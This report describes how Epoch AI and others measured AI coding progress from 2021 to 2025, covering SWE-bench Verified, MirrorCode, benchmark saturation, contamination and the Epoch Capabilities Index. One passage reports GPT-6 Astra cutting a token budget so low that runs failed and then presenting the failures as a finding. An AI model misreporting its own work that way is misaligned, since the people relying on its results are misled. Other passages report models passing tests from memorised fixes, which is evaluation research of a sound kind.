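# Epoch AI's measurements of progress in AI coding, 2021 to 2025

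## Coding benchmarks and Epoch AI's collection of scores

Epoch AI is an independent nonprofit that collects data on artificial intelligence and analyses trends in the field. Its *What is Epoch?* says it began as an effort to curate data on AI models. Since late 2024 it has also published scores from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. These scores are a main public source on how fast AI models improved at programming between 2021 and 2025. However, most of Epoch's trend findings concern general ability, of which coding is one part, alongside science and mathematics.

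Epoch opened its AI Benchmarking Hub, a public website of scores, on 27 November 2024. People who followed the field often had to rely on AI companies' claims about their own models, and Epoch AI (2024) offered independent, standardised tests as an alternative. The first release covered two benchmarks, neither of them on coding: GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and MATH Level 5, the hardest problems from a collection of high-school competition mathematics.

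Most of Epoch AI's money comes from philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists grants totaling about $48 million from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, between June 2022 and October 2026, with nearly half of that in the latest grant. AI companies also pay for some of the work. Google DeepMind and xAI paid for model evaluations in 2025, and OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledges that Google DeepMind also supported the research paper from which Epoch took the method for its combined capability index. Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch's report *AI in 2030* as well.

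A company whose models appear in the rankings helped pay for the ranking method. Epoch holds full rights over the index and says it considers editorial independence when choosing partners. Public access is a stronger safeguard, since anyone can download the scores and, for many of Epoch's own tests, read the full record of what the model did.

### From single functions to whole repositories

In most coding benchmarks, a program runs the model's code against prepared tests and gives credit for a task only if the tests pass. Nobody has to judge the answers, so scoring takes little effort. But a test checks only what its author thought to check, so wrong code can pass. Correct code can also fail if a test requires a particular approach.

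OpenAI released HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, in July 2021. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. Unit tests then call the function with known inputs to check whether it works. OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on public code, solved 28.8% of the problems on its first attempt. In May 2024 OpenAI reported 90.2% for GPT-4o, and a month later Anthropic reported 92% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

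Later benchmarks also used short, self-contained tasks, but harder ones. LiveCodeBench (2024) collects programming contest problems and records when each was published. Testers can then use only problems published after a model's training data ends, which guards against contamination (the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in the training data). Aider Polyglot, from the makers of the coding assistant Aider, consists of 225 difficult practice exercises in six programming languages. A model that fails an exercise is given the test output and a second try.

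Most of a programmer's work is changing large programs that other people wrote, and the earlier benchmarks bear little resemblance to it. SWE-bench Verified uses 500 real bug reports and change requests from 12 Python projects. The model is given the whole repository and has to find the relevant code before it can fix anything.

### Epoch's own runs and borrowed scores

For some benchmarks in the Hub, Epoch AI runs the models itself, using the open-source evaluation library Inspect and the same documented settings throughout. It repeats most runs of its question-and-answer tests, often 16 times, and reports the uncertainty. For other benchmarks, it takes scores from official leaderboards or primary sources and relies on their maintainers for accuracy. These scores can differ in prompts, number of attempts and supporting software, often without documentation.

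A developer's reported score can differ greatly from Epoch's. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, plus or minus three points. Epoch attributes the gap to evaluation settings but cannot say which ones, because developers often do not publish theirs. Repository tasks involve far more settings, such as which tools the model gets and how long it may work, so coding scores from different sources probably deserve even more suspicion.

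Testing every model with the same setup makes their scores comparable under those conditions, but the conditions suit some models badly. Yi-34B-Chat, an open model from 2023, averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing earns 25%. It lost points because Epoch's scoring gives no credit for answers that aren't in the required format.

Developers' own figures carry a further risk, since a company can publish only the results that make its model look good. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk in *Epoch Capabilities Index* and addresses it by combining developers' figures with scores from its own runs and from independent leaderboards, which are reported whether or not they are favorable. This works best for recent models, which have plenty of independent scores.

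The Hub started collecting coding scores late. Epoch's *2024 Impact Report* listed SWE-bench among its plans for 2025, and SWE-bench Verified became the main coding test that Epoch runs itself. Epoch takes Aider Polyglot results from outside sources, and it added its own benchmark, MirrorCode, in 2026. It also named SciCodeBench and SWE-Lancer as candidates for inclusion. SWE-bench Verified and Aider Polyglot both date from the second half of 2024, so any scores they provide for the first three years of the period were measured retrospectively.

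Epoch AI has few scores from before 2023 in any subject. It can run only models it can access, which excludes Gopher (2021) and PaLM (2022), two of the most capable language models of their day, because their developers kept them for internal use. One dataset that Epoch published with its index covers three mathematics benchmarks, and the oldest model in it is Meta's LLaMA, from February 2023. Epoch later added scores going back to December 2021 but warns that they are very uncertain. For older benchmarks, it used developers' reports, the source most open to selective reporting. Any claim about the pace of progress in 2021 or 2022 therefore relies on the weakest data in the collection.

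### How quickly benchmarks stop being useful

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. If two models get 97% and 98%, the difference may be due to luck or a few faulty tasks, and a much stronger model could score only a point or two higher. Benchmarks also fail to separate weak models from even weaker ones when all of them score near zero. Each benchmark is therefore informative over only a limited range of ability, so a record covering several years has to combine many of them.

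Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years, and HumanEval falls at the slow end of that range. Epoch researcher Anson Ho has since said on the organisation's podcast that most benchmarks now saturate within months, and that very good ones may last a year or two. He was giving an impression to start a debate, not reporting a count. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, responded with the example of GPQA, which appeared at the end of 2023 and in Burnham's view was saturated only in the winter of 2025.

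Burnham also suggested that saturation comes in waves. GPT-4 saturated many of the easier language tests, and reasoning models, which work through a long chain of steps before answering, saturated several mathematics tests. Coding agents that "just work" then solved tasks that benchmark builders had thought were hard. If this is right, the average lifetime of benchmarks is a poor guide to how long any single one will last, because that depends on whether the next jump in capability affects its kind of task.

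The most systematic evidence comes from outside Epoch. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which the large developers use regularly. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, which a new type of model may end.

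Their measurement is looser than their definition. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical error expected in that gap. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the result, so it is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. They use the best observed score as the ceiling, so five models bunched at 40% can get the same saturation rating as five bunched at 95%. On this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation (at least 0.7).

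The "nearly half" figure also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate error. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of test items with its square root, which makes the assumed error much larger. For example, suppose the best model scores 77% on a benchmark of 500 tasks and the fifth-best scores 72%. With the square root, the expected error in the gap between them is about 13 points and the index is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. With all 500 tasks, the error is under 3 points and the index is about 0.04, which counts as low.

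Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice by using the full number of items instead. The benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, with most of the others moving to a neighbouring band. Their ranking of benchmarks is solid, but the count of 29 is less reliable and could only have been lower with full test sizes.

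Several popular defences made no visible difference to saturation:

- Benchmarks with private test questions were as saturated as public ones, although the sample had only four private benchmarks, too few to settle the matter.
- Open-ended answers did no better than multiple choice.
- Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, but they were also younger, and age explained most of the advantage.

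Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated. This is partly due to the saturation formula, since more items mean a smaller expected error. Benchmarks written by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age.

A benchmark's age was only weakly related to whether it was saturated. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. These figures describe a single point in time, so they don't show how long any one benchmark took to saturate. They are broadly consistent with Epoch's view that benchmarks have short lifetimes, since a large share can no longer rank the leading models within two years.

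### MirrorCode and the move to longer tasks

Epoch built MirrorCode, a coding benchmark whose tasks can be made harder. Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who led the work, wanted a single task format that could range from a ten-line utility to the largest existing software projects. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) reported preliminary results in April 2026, and the full release followed in June. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what advanced AI systems can do, co-developed the benchmark and funded it with a grant.

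The task is to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The model gets the program's documentation and some example tests. It can run the original any number of times and study the output, but it cannot see the source code or access the internet. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters for programming languages and bioinformatics tools. Each has hundreds to thousands of test cases, about a third of which are hidden from the model, so memorising the answers to the visible ones does not help. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program reproduces the original's output exactly on every test.

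MirrorCode also allows larger budgets than many coding benchmarks, which cap spending at between $1 and $10 a task. Scores under such caps may reflect the cap as much as the model's ability. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

At the June launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came first with a solve rate of 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Every model still failed the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes an estimate from the launch findings that the leading models of mid-2025 would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility. This estimate is more useful than the launch scores for judging how well models could build whole programs by 2025.

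In the showcase example, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that the same job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. A footnote adds that the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so gotree remains unsolved under the benchmark's rule. The remaining test matters little, since it concerns a rarely used command for date annotations. The estimate of human time is a bigger reason for caution. On the podcast, Adamczewski said that the project had no data on how long people take, and called a similar guess for another program "extremely speculative".

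Contamination is a risk here too, because the targets are open-source programs that were very likely in the models' training data. Epoch screened for memorised code and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that did. Memorisation therefore cannot explain most of the results, though Epoch does not rule out that it helps. The task is also unusual in that few software projects start with a specification as complete as MirrorCode's, which tells models exactly what the finished program must do and lets them check their work against the original at any time.

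Adamczewski expected MirrorCode to be very hard for AI, but models had saturated many of the tasks written early in the project before its release. Epoch's current leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs and uses 15 medium and large ones, each in two programming languages. Each attempt can take up to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Epoch AI warns that these scores are not directly comparable with those in the original MirrorCode paper, which covered all 25 programs and allowed a tenth as many tokens for most attempts.

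## What Epoch found by running SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a repair that programmers made to a real project. One task concerns Django, a Python framework for building websites. Someone reported that Django searched its database for a matching account even when a login attempt had no username. The model gets this report and Django's code from just before the repair. It has to find the function responsible and write a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows the human repair, which added two lines that make the function stop if the username or the password is missing.

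A program then applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-Pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Pass-to-Pass tests already pass on the old code and must still pass after the patch, so they catch damage to other features. A patch could easily cause such damage here. Some websites identify users by something other than a username, such as an email address, and the login function looks for that if it finds no username. A check placed before that step would lock those users out. The model never sees the new tests, and it gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

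### Top scores and who measured them

Most of the record scores come from the models' own developers. Epoch's runs of the same models scored roughly ten points lower. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), Epoch's review of the benchmark, quotes the two earliest scores in the table below. Most of the later Anthropic figures come from two compilations, Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* and There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*. The last column is calculated from a METR study that counted the passing patches in Epoch's runs on 95 of the 500 tasks.

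| Date | Model | Score | Who reported it | Epoch's run, 95 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | OpenAI | – |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | Anthropic | 54% |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | Anthropic | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | OpenAI | 64% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | Anthropic | 66% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | Anthropic | – |
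| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | Anthropic | – |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | Vals AI | – |

A sample of 95 tasks has a sampling error of about five points, but METR found that pass rates on it closely matched those on the full set. In Epoch's run, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, passed 32% of the same tasks. So scores also doubled in a little over a year in Epoch's own runs, with most of the gain coming before mid-2025.

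Growth then seemed to stall before picking up again. By Keenable's count, five successive Anthropic scores from May 2025 to February 2026 added less than nine points in total. The final score in the table comes from *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard run by the testing company Vals AI, rather than from Epoch or a model developer. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because it is saturated. A co-creator of SWE-bench had already called it saturated at 93.9% in a Hacker News comment.

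### Small repairs in famous projects

Before the benchmark's release, human annotators estimated how long each repair would take an experienced engineer who knew the project. They put 39% of the tasks at under 15 minutes, another 52% at between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three of the 500 at more than four hours. Tasks with longer estimates also had larger human repairs, which averaged five lines of changed code for tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 14 for those rated at 15 minutes to an hour, and about 50 for those rated at one to four hours.

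The ratings may still be too low. Brand and Denain cite a small trial in which METR had engineers fix six of the issues. The four rated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six issues are too few to correct the ratings, and the engineers may not have known the projects, whereas the annotators had assumed familiarity with them.

The tasks are also limited in variety. Nearly half come from Django, and five of the 12 projects supply over 80%. Bug fixes make up 87%, with a few feature requests and some reorganising of existing code. Much of this follows from how the benchmark's makers chose the tasks. They needed repairs that came with tests, which favours small, isolated bugs. Annotators then removed reports that were too vague, although engineers often have to work from such reports.

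Brand and Denain concluded that a saturated SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. Models have now saturated the benchmark. The strength of this evidence depends on whether they worked out the fixes or remembered them, and Brand and Denain rated the risk of contamination as high. The tasks have not changed since October 2023, half date from 2020 or earlier, and the projects are public code that model developers routinely use for training.

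### The software around the model

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to open files, run commands and apply its edits. This software, called a scaffold, also sets the model's instructions and budget. GPT-4o scored 23% with the SWE-Agent scaffold and 33.2% with Agentless. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 62.3% to 70.2% when Anthropic used a custom scaffold.

The largest gap was for R1-0528, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported 57.6% with the Agentless scaffold, while Epoch measured 33% with its own setup. Epoch was using tools from SWE-Agent at the time, and Brand and Denain found that some models often could not call them correctly, which made the attempt fail. Developers tune their models for some scaffolds more than others. Some scaffolds also have the model write several fixes and then pick one, which costs more and raises the score.

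Epoch's 33% therefore partly measures how well R1-0528 handled unfamiliar tools. That skill matters in a coding agent, but anyone deploying the model would choose a scaffold that suited it. Switching scaffolds also changes the scores of newer models, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, according to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*. The record rose by only six points between August and November 2025, so a better scaffold alone could produce a gain of that size.

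### Version 2.0.0

Epoch replaced its setup on 12 February 2026. The new one, described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, gives models a command line and two editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. It runs 484 of the 500 tasks and leaves out 16 that do not work reliably on Epoch's machines, for example because their tests need internet access. Omitting those tasks would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on the benchmark's official leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

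The higher token limits probably matter much more. In 2025 Epoch AI described runs with a cap of 300,000 tokens per task. A model's scaffold resends the whole conversation with every request, and all of it counted towards the cap. Each run used 100 to 150 million tokens, or 200,000 to 300,000 per task. The average attempt therefore ended close to the limit, and many must have run out of tokens before the model had finished. Version 2.0.0 allows 2 million new tokens and 20 million stored from earlier requests. Epoch has seen models hit these limits only in unusual cases, such as when they get stuck in a loop.

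One change works in the opposite direction: the new setup deletes the repository's history from after the task's date. A repository normally contains a record of every edit, and the copies used for testing could include later edits, among them the human fix. Epoch AI had pointed out in 2025 that a model could look up the answer there, though it thought this unlikely with the models of the time.

Epoch AI says that scores improved "significantly" but gives no figure. A blog post, gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), relays two scores from after the upgrade. GPT-5.1 scored 68%, still about eight points below the 76.3% that OpenAI reported, and GPT-5.2 scored 74%.

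Epoch changed the tools, limits and history all at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A 2025 model's old score also cannot be compared with a 2026 model's new score, since part of the difference comes from the setup. Epoch re-ran what it calls key models, and its default graph now shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards. The old scores may also have understated progress, if the cap cut short newer models that could have made good use of longer attempts. Testing this guess would require old and new scores for the same models.

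### Faulty tasks and remembered answers

Some tasks are faulty, so a correct fix fails. To find them, Brand and Denain listed the tasks that none of the five best entries on the public leaderboard had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) invalid. They give the number of unsolved tasks as 85 in one sentence and 80 in another, but at the same rate either number implies 28 to 30 invalid tasks, or about 6% of the benchmark. If the rate also holds for tasks that only one or two entries had solved, the total rises to 10%.

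Epoch put the share of invalid tasks at 5 to 10%, which it called "relatively low". It had judged tasks strictly to find an upper limit. For example, it counted one task as invalid because the issue report mentioned negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes, which a careful programmer might have handled anyway.

OpenAI published a much harsher audit in February 2026. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them, which is 59.4% of the tasks reviewed and 16.4% of all 500. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the 138 tasks were chosen for being difficult.

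Most of the faults were of two kinds. In 49 tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the repair. For example, one set of tests calls a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a repair that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered extra work that the description left out. One such task came from a change that fixed three separate bugs in a mathematics library, and its tests check all three although the description mentions only one.

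| | Epoch, June 2025 | OpenAI, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks examined | 40 of the 80 or 85 that five leading entries all failed | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently |
| Judged faulty | 14 (35%) | 82 (59.4%) |
| Share of all 500 tasks | 5–10%, by extrapolation | at least 16.4% |

The two estimates disagree even when both are calculated as shares of the same total. OpenAI's is well above the top of Epoch's range, and it is a minimum because OpenAI's engineers did not look at the other 362 tasks. OpenAI examined more tasks and had more people check each one, so its count deserves more weight.

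However, the latest scores do not fit either estimate easily. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, which means it failed only 15 of the 500 tasks. Unless someone had repaired the tests, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI called faulty. Some of these may have been easier than the reviewers thought, because a model can sometimes infer an unstated requirement from a project's conventions. The other explanation is that the answers were in the model's training data.

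OpenAI had seen signs of this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require an option called `edit_only`, which the task description does not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the option and the approximate version of Django that introduced it.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models over 15 turns and find out what they had memorized. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a deleted passage of code and its comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix from only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 reproduced the new condition in the Django login task exactly from part of the task's description. OpenAI called this the exact human fix, but the published reply puts the check before the step that looks for an email address, which is the mistake that would lock people out.

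These examples prove that all three models were trained on some of the tasks. They do not show how much this raised the models' scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the question, as Anthropic held the record when OpenAI stopped reporting scores and advised others to do the same. However, OpenAI published the evidence against its own model. It also withdrew its recommendation of a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement after a similar audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

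Epoch AI now runs its own programme of benchmark reviews, announced in October 2026, and labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". The benchmark's page still cites the estimate of 5 to 10%.

### Would the projects accept the patches?

Passing the tests is a lower standard than a real project applies. Before a change is accepted, a maintainer (someone responsible for the project's code) reads it and may ask for improvements. In March 2026 METR published a study of how models' patches would fare in such a review. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which account for 95 of the tasks. They reviewed 296 patches from Epoch's runs of five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without being told whether a person or a model had written them.

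Maintainers do not always agree about what is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had once accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers would accept for 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would have been rejected. The adjusted scores averaged 24 points below the test scores. Some rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or failed to fix the bug.

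The study also shows that test results and maintainers' verdicts can each miss progress that the other captures. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have accepted hardly any more of its patches. On many tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 wrote code that worked but was poorly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more tasks than Opus 4 and improved mainly in code quality.

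METR also found that the adjusted scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. This result is weak, because it reverses for scikit-learn. When only the record-setting models are counted, the difference also shrinks to about four points a year, with a margin of error far larger than that. The gap between the scores themselves is much more dependable and appears in all three projects.

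The models were at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after a review. METR also expects that better instructions would fix many of the style problems. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the models because tests would normally be required. The study covered only one scaffold and included no models from 2026.

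METR also checked whether the tests reject good patches by showing maintainers 31 patches that had failed. The maintainers would have accepted a patch for only one of the 27 tasks involved. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that faulty tests often reject correct work. Both results can be right, however, because the sample is small and maintainers may reject a working patch that is badly written.

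### Epoch's own work as a test

Epoch has since tried a test that is closer to a job, giving models tasks that its staff do regularly and marking the results by the standards it applies to employees. The first round, in October 2026, used six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Only part of this work is coding. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. On every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision.

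Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about what the models could do.

In November Epoch repeated the test with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its combined capability index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard. The selection of tasks makes such a result more likely, because Epoch had already removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

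## Whether progress sped up, and how well it could be forecast

SWE-bench Verified covers too short a period to show whether coding ability grew faster in 2025 than in 2022. For longer comparisons, Epoch uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale of general ability that combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, only a handful of which test programming. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

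### How the index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It rests on one formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. If all the tasks are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a model that can solve one can solve most of the others.

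Nobody observes these three quantities directly, so a program estimates them by finding the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. This works because many models have been tested on some of the same benchmarks. The fit uses no release dates or computing power figures, so it doesn't force capability to rise over time. In late 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian fit, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity. A model's index score is now the average of its range. The trend results below all come from the earlier method.

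The formula also shows how long a benchmark should stay useful. A model scores 80% when its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty by ln(0.8/0.2)/α, or 1.39/α points, and 20% when it falls short by the same amount. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes a gain of 2.77/α points. The table converts this into time at 8 and 15 points a year, roughly Epoch's estimates of the rate of progress before and after April 2024.

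| Benchmark | Slope | Points from 20% to 80% | Time at 15 points a year | Time at 8 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 0.21 | 13 | 11 months | 20 months |
| WeirdML (machine-learning code) | 0.08 | 35 | 28 months | 52 months |
| SWE-bench Verified (rough estimate) | 0.07–0.10 | 28–40 | 22–32 months | 42–59 months |

The slopes for ARC-AGI and WeirdML come from Epoch, but the range for SWE-bench Verified is calculated from two pairs of scores. In Epoch's runs on 95 of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 32% and GPT-5 passed 64%, which implies a slope of about 0.07. The developers reported scores of 33.2% for GPT-4o and 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which imply a slope of about 0.10.

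ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty on Epoch's scale, but one should take more than twice as long as the other to saturate. A run of quickly saturated benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that progress has sped up, because scores on the newer benchmarks may rise more steeply with model capability.

### The break in April 2024

Epoch AI checked whether the pace of progress changed across the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, with the date of the break estimated from the data. In the best fit, the break fell on 8 April 2024, and the record rose 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after.

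The speed-up is fairly well supported, but its size and date are uncertain. The 90% interval for the ratio of the later rate of progress to the earlier one runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch links the speed-up to reasoning models, but the first of these came out in September 2024, after the interval ends.

The slower rate is also an average over an uneven period. In Epoch's data, the record rose from 109 in mid-December 2021 to 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year. It then rose less than two points in 13 months. So the break partly marks the end of a lull after GPT-4, and progress in 2022 may have been almost as fast as in 2025. The early scores are too uncertain to settle this. The score of 109 belongs to Google's GLaM model, and its interval runs from 89 to 116.

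Ho and colleagues had found a break in the same month with an earlier version of the data. Progress after the break was 1.95 times as fast as before, just under the factor of 2 they required to count an acceleration as detected. They also ran their detector on simulated data with a constant rate of progress, and it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. They recommend using the detector only as a prompt for further investigation.

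### The retest with reasoning models

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* applied a stricter test to eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated this. Fitting past data closely therefore gave a curve no advantage unless it also predicted later data.

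Epoch tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Progress sped up on the first three measures. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions for those three. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

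Several curves that bend upwards gradually fit the data nearly as well. The choice of curve affects forecasts, because one that keeps bending upwards soon rises far above a straight line. The cause is also uncertain, because developers began using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) in the same few months. The term "reasoning model" therefore covers several changes.

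Using data to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated progress at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. Epoch counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so this partly compares an earlier period with a later one.

### Did coding speed up?

Two of the four measures are about programming, and only one of them shows progress speeding up. Growth in METR's time horizon, which is based mostly on software tasks, sped up. A single straight line best fitted the results from WeirdML V2, which tests models on writing machine-learning code.

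Epoch AI suggests that working conditions explain the difference. In WeirdML V2, a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. If so, the speed-up is in the kind of work coding agents do, where a model can run commands, see what fails and try again. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a speed-up there.

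Epoch also warns that the measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, and developers have deliberately targeted them. Progress in general ability may therefore have sped up less than the index suggests. This concern is weaker for coding, but it still applies to aspects of coding that tests don't check, such as whether a maintainer would accept the code.

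Epoch AI publishes a separate index for software engineering, but its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that this index can't show how fast coding improved. The index keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit, re-estimates each model's capability from software benchmarks alone, and then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 again. This forces it to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, even if coding improved twice as fast.

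Comparing coding scores with general scores can show which models are unusually good at coding for their general level. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that in most generations, Anthropic's models have scored higher in software engineering than their general score. They score lower in mathematics, though Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point of their general scores. A Claude model and an OpenAI model with the same general score therefore probably differ in coding ability.

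### The link to METR's time horizon

An index point has no everyday meaning, so Ho and colleagues tried to translate the scale into METR's time horizons. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that METR had tested, then used it to predict the time horizons of the rest. The predictions accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). According to Epoch AI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched.

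SWE-bench Verified predicted poorly in the same test, although METR's tasks are also mostly software. Its R² was negative, which means that guessing the average for every model would have been more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher on the benchmark than expected from its general capability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores lower. Averaging over many benchmarks smooths out such quirks. The comparison also involved few models, so the exact ranking of benchmarks as predictors means little.

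A formula with a high R² on a logarithmic scale can still make large errors for individual models. The paper's formula gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 180 minutes, and METR measured 137 minutes. For the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it gives 8 minutes, and METR measured 19.

### Are the points equal in size?

A claim that the pace of progress doubled assumes that a point means the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nothing guarantees this. The S-shaped curve determines the spacing between models, and Lewis points out that other curves can fit the scores equally well. On the S-shaped curve, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%.

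Ho and colleagues provide evidence for that point. They replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about equally well. They did not report the rate of progress estimated with the straight line. They did test the choice of benchmarks by dropping some at random 100 times, and the yearly rate stayed within about a fifth of its original value.

Lewis regards the choice of curve as a minor problem, since it barely changes the overall picture. The more serious objection is that benchmark makers design their tests to separate the models of the day, so a change in benchmark design could look like a change in the models. The formula can distinguish the two only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, which Lewis doubts. METR's time horizon also sped up in 2024, but Lewis thinks the speed-up in both measures could be a shared artefact.

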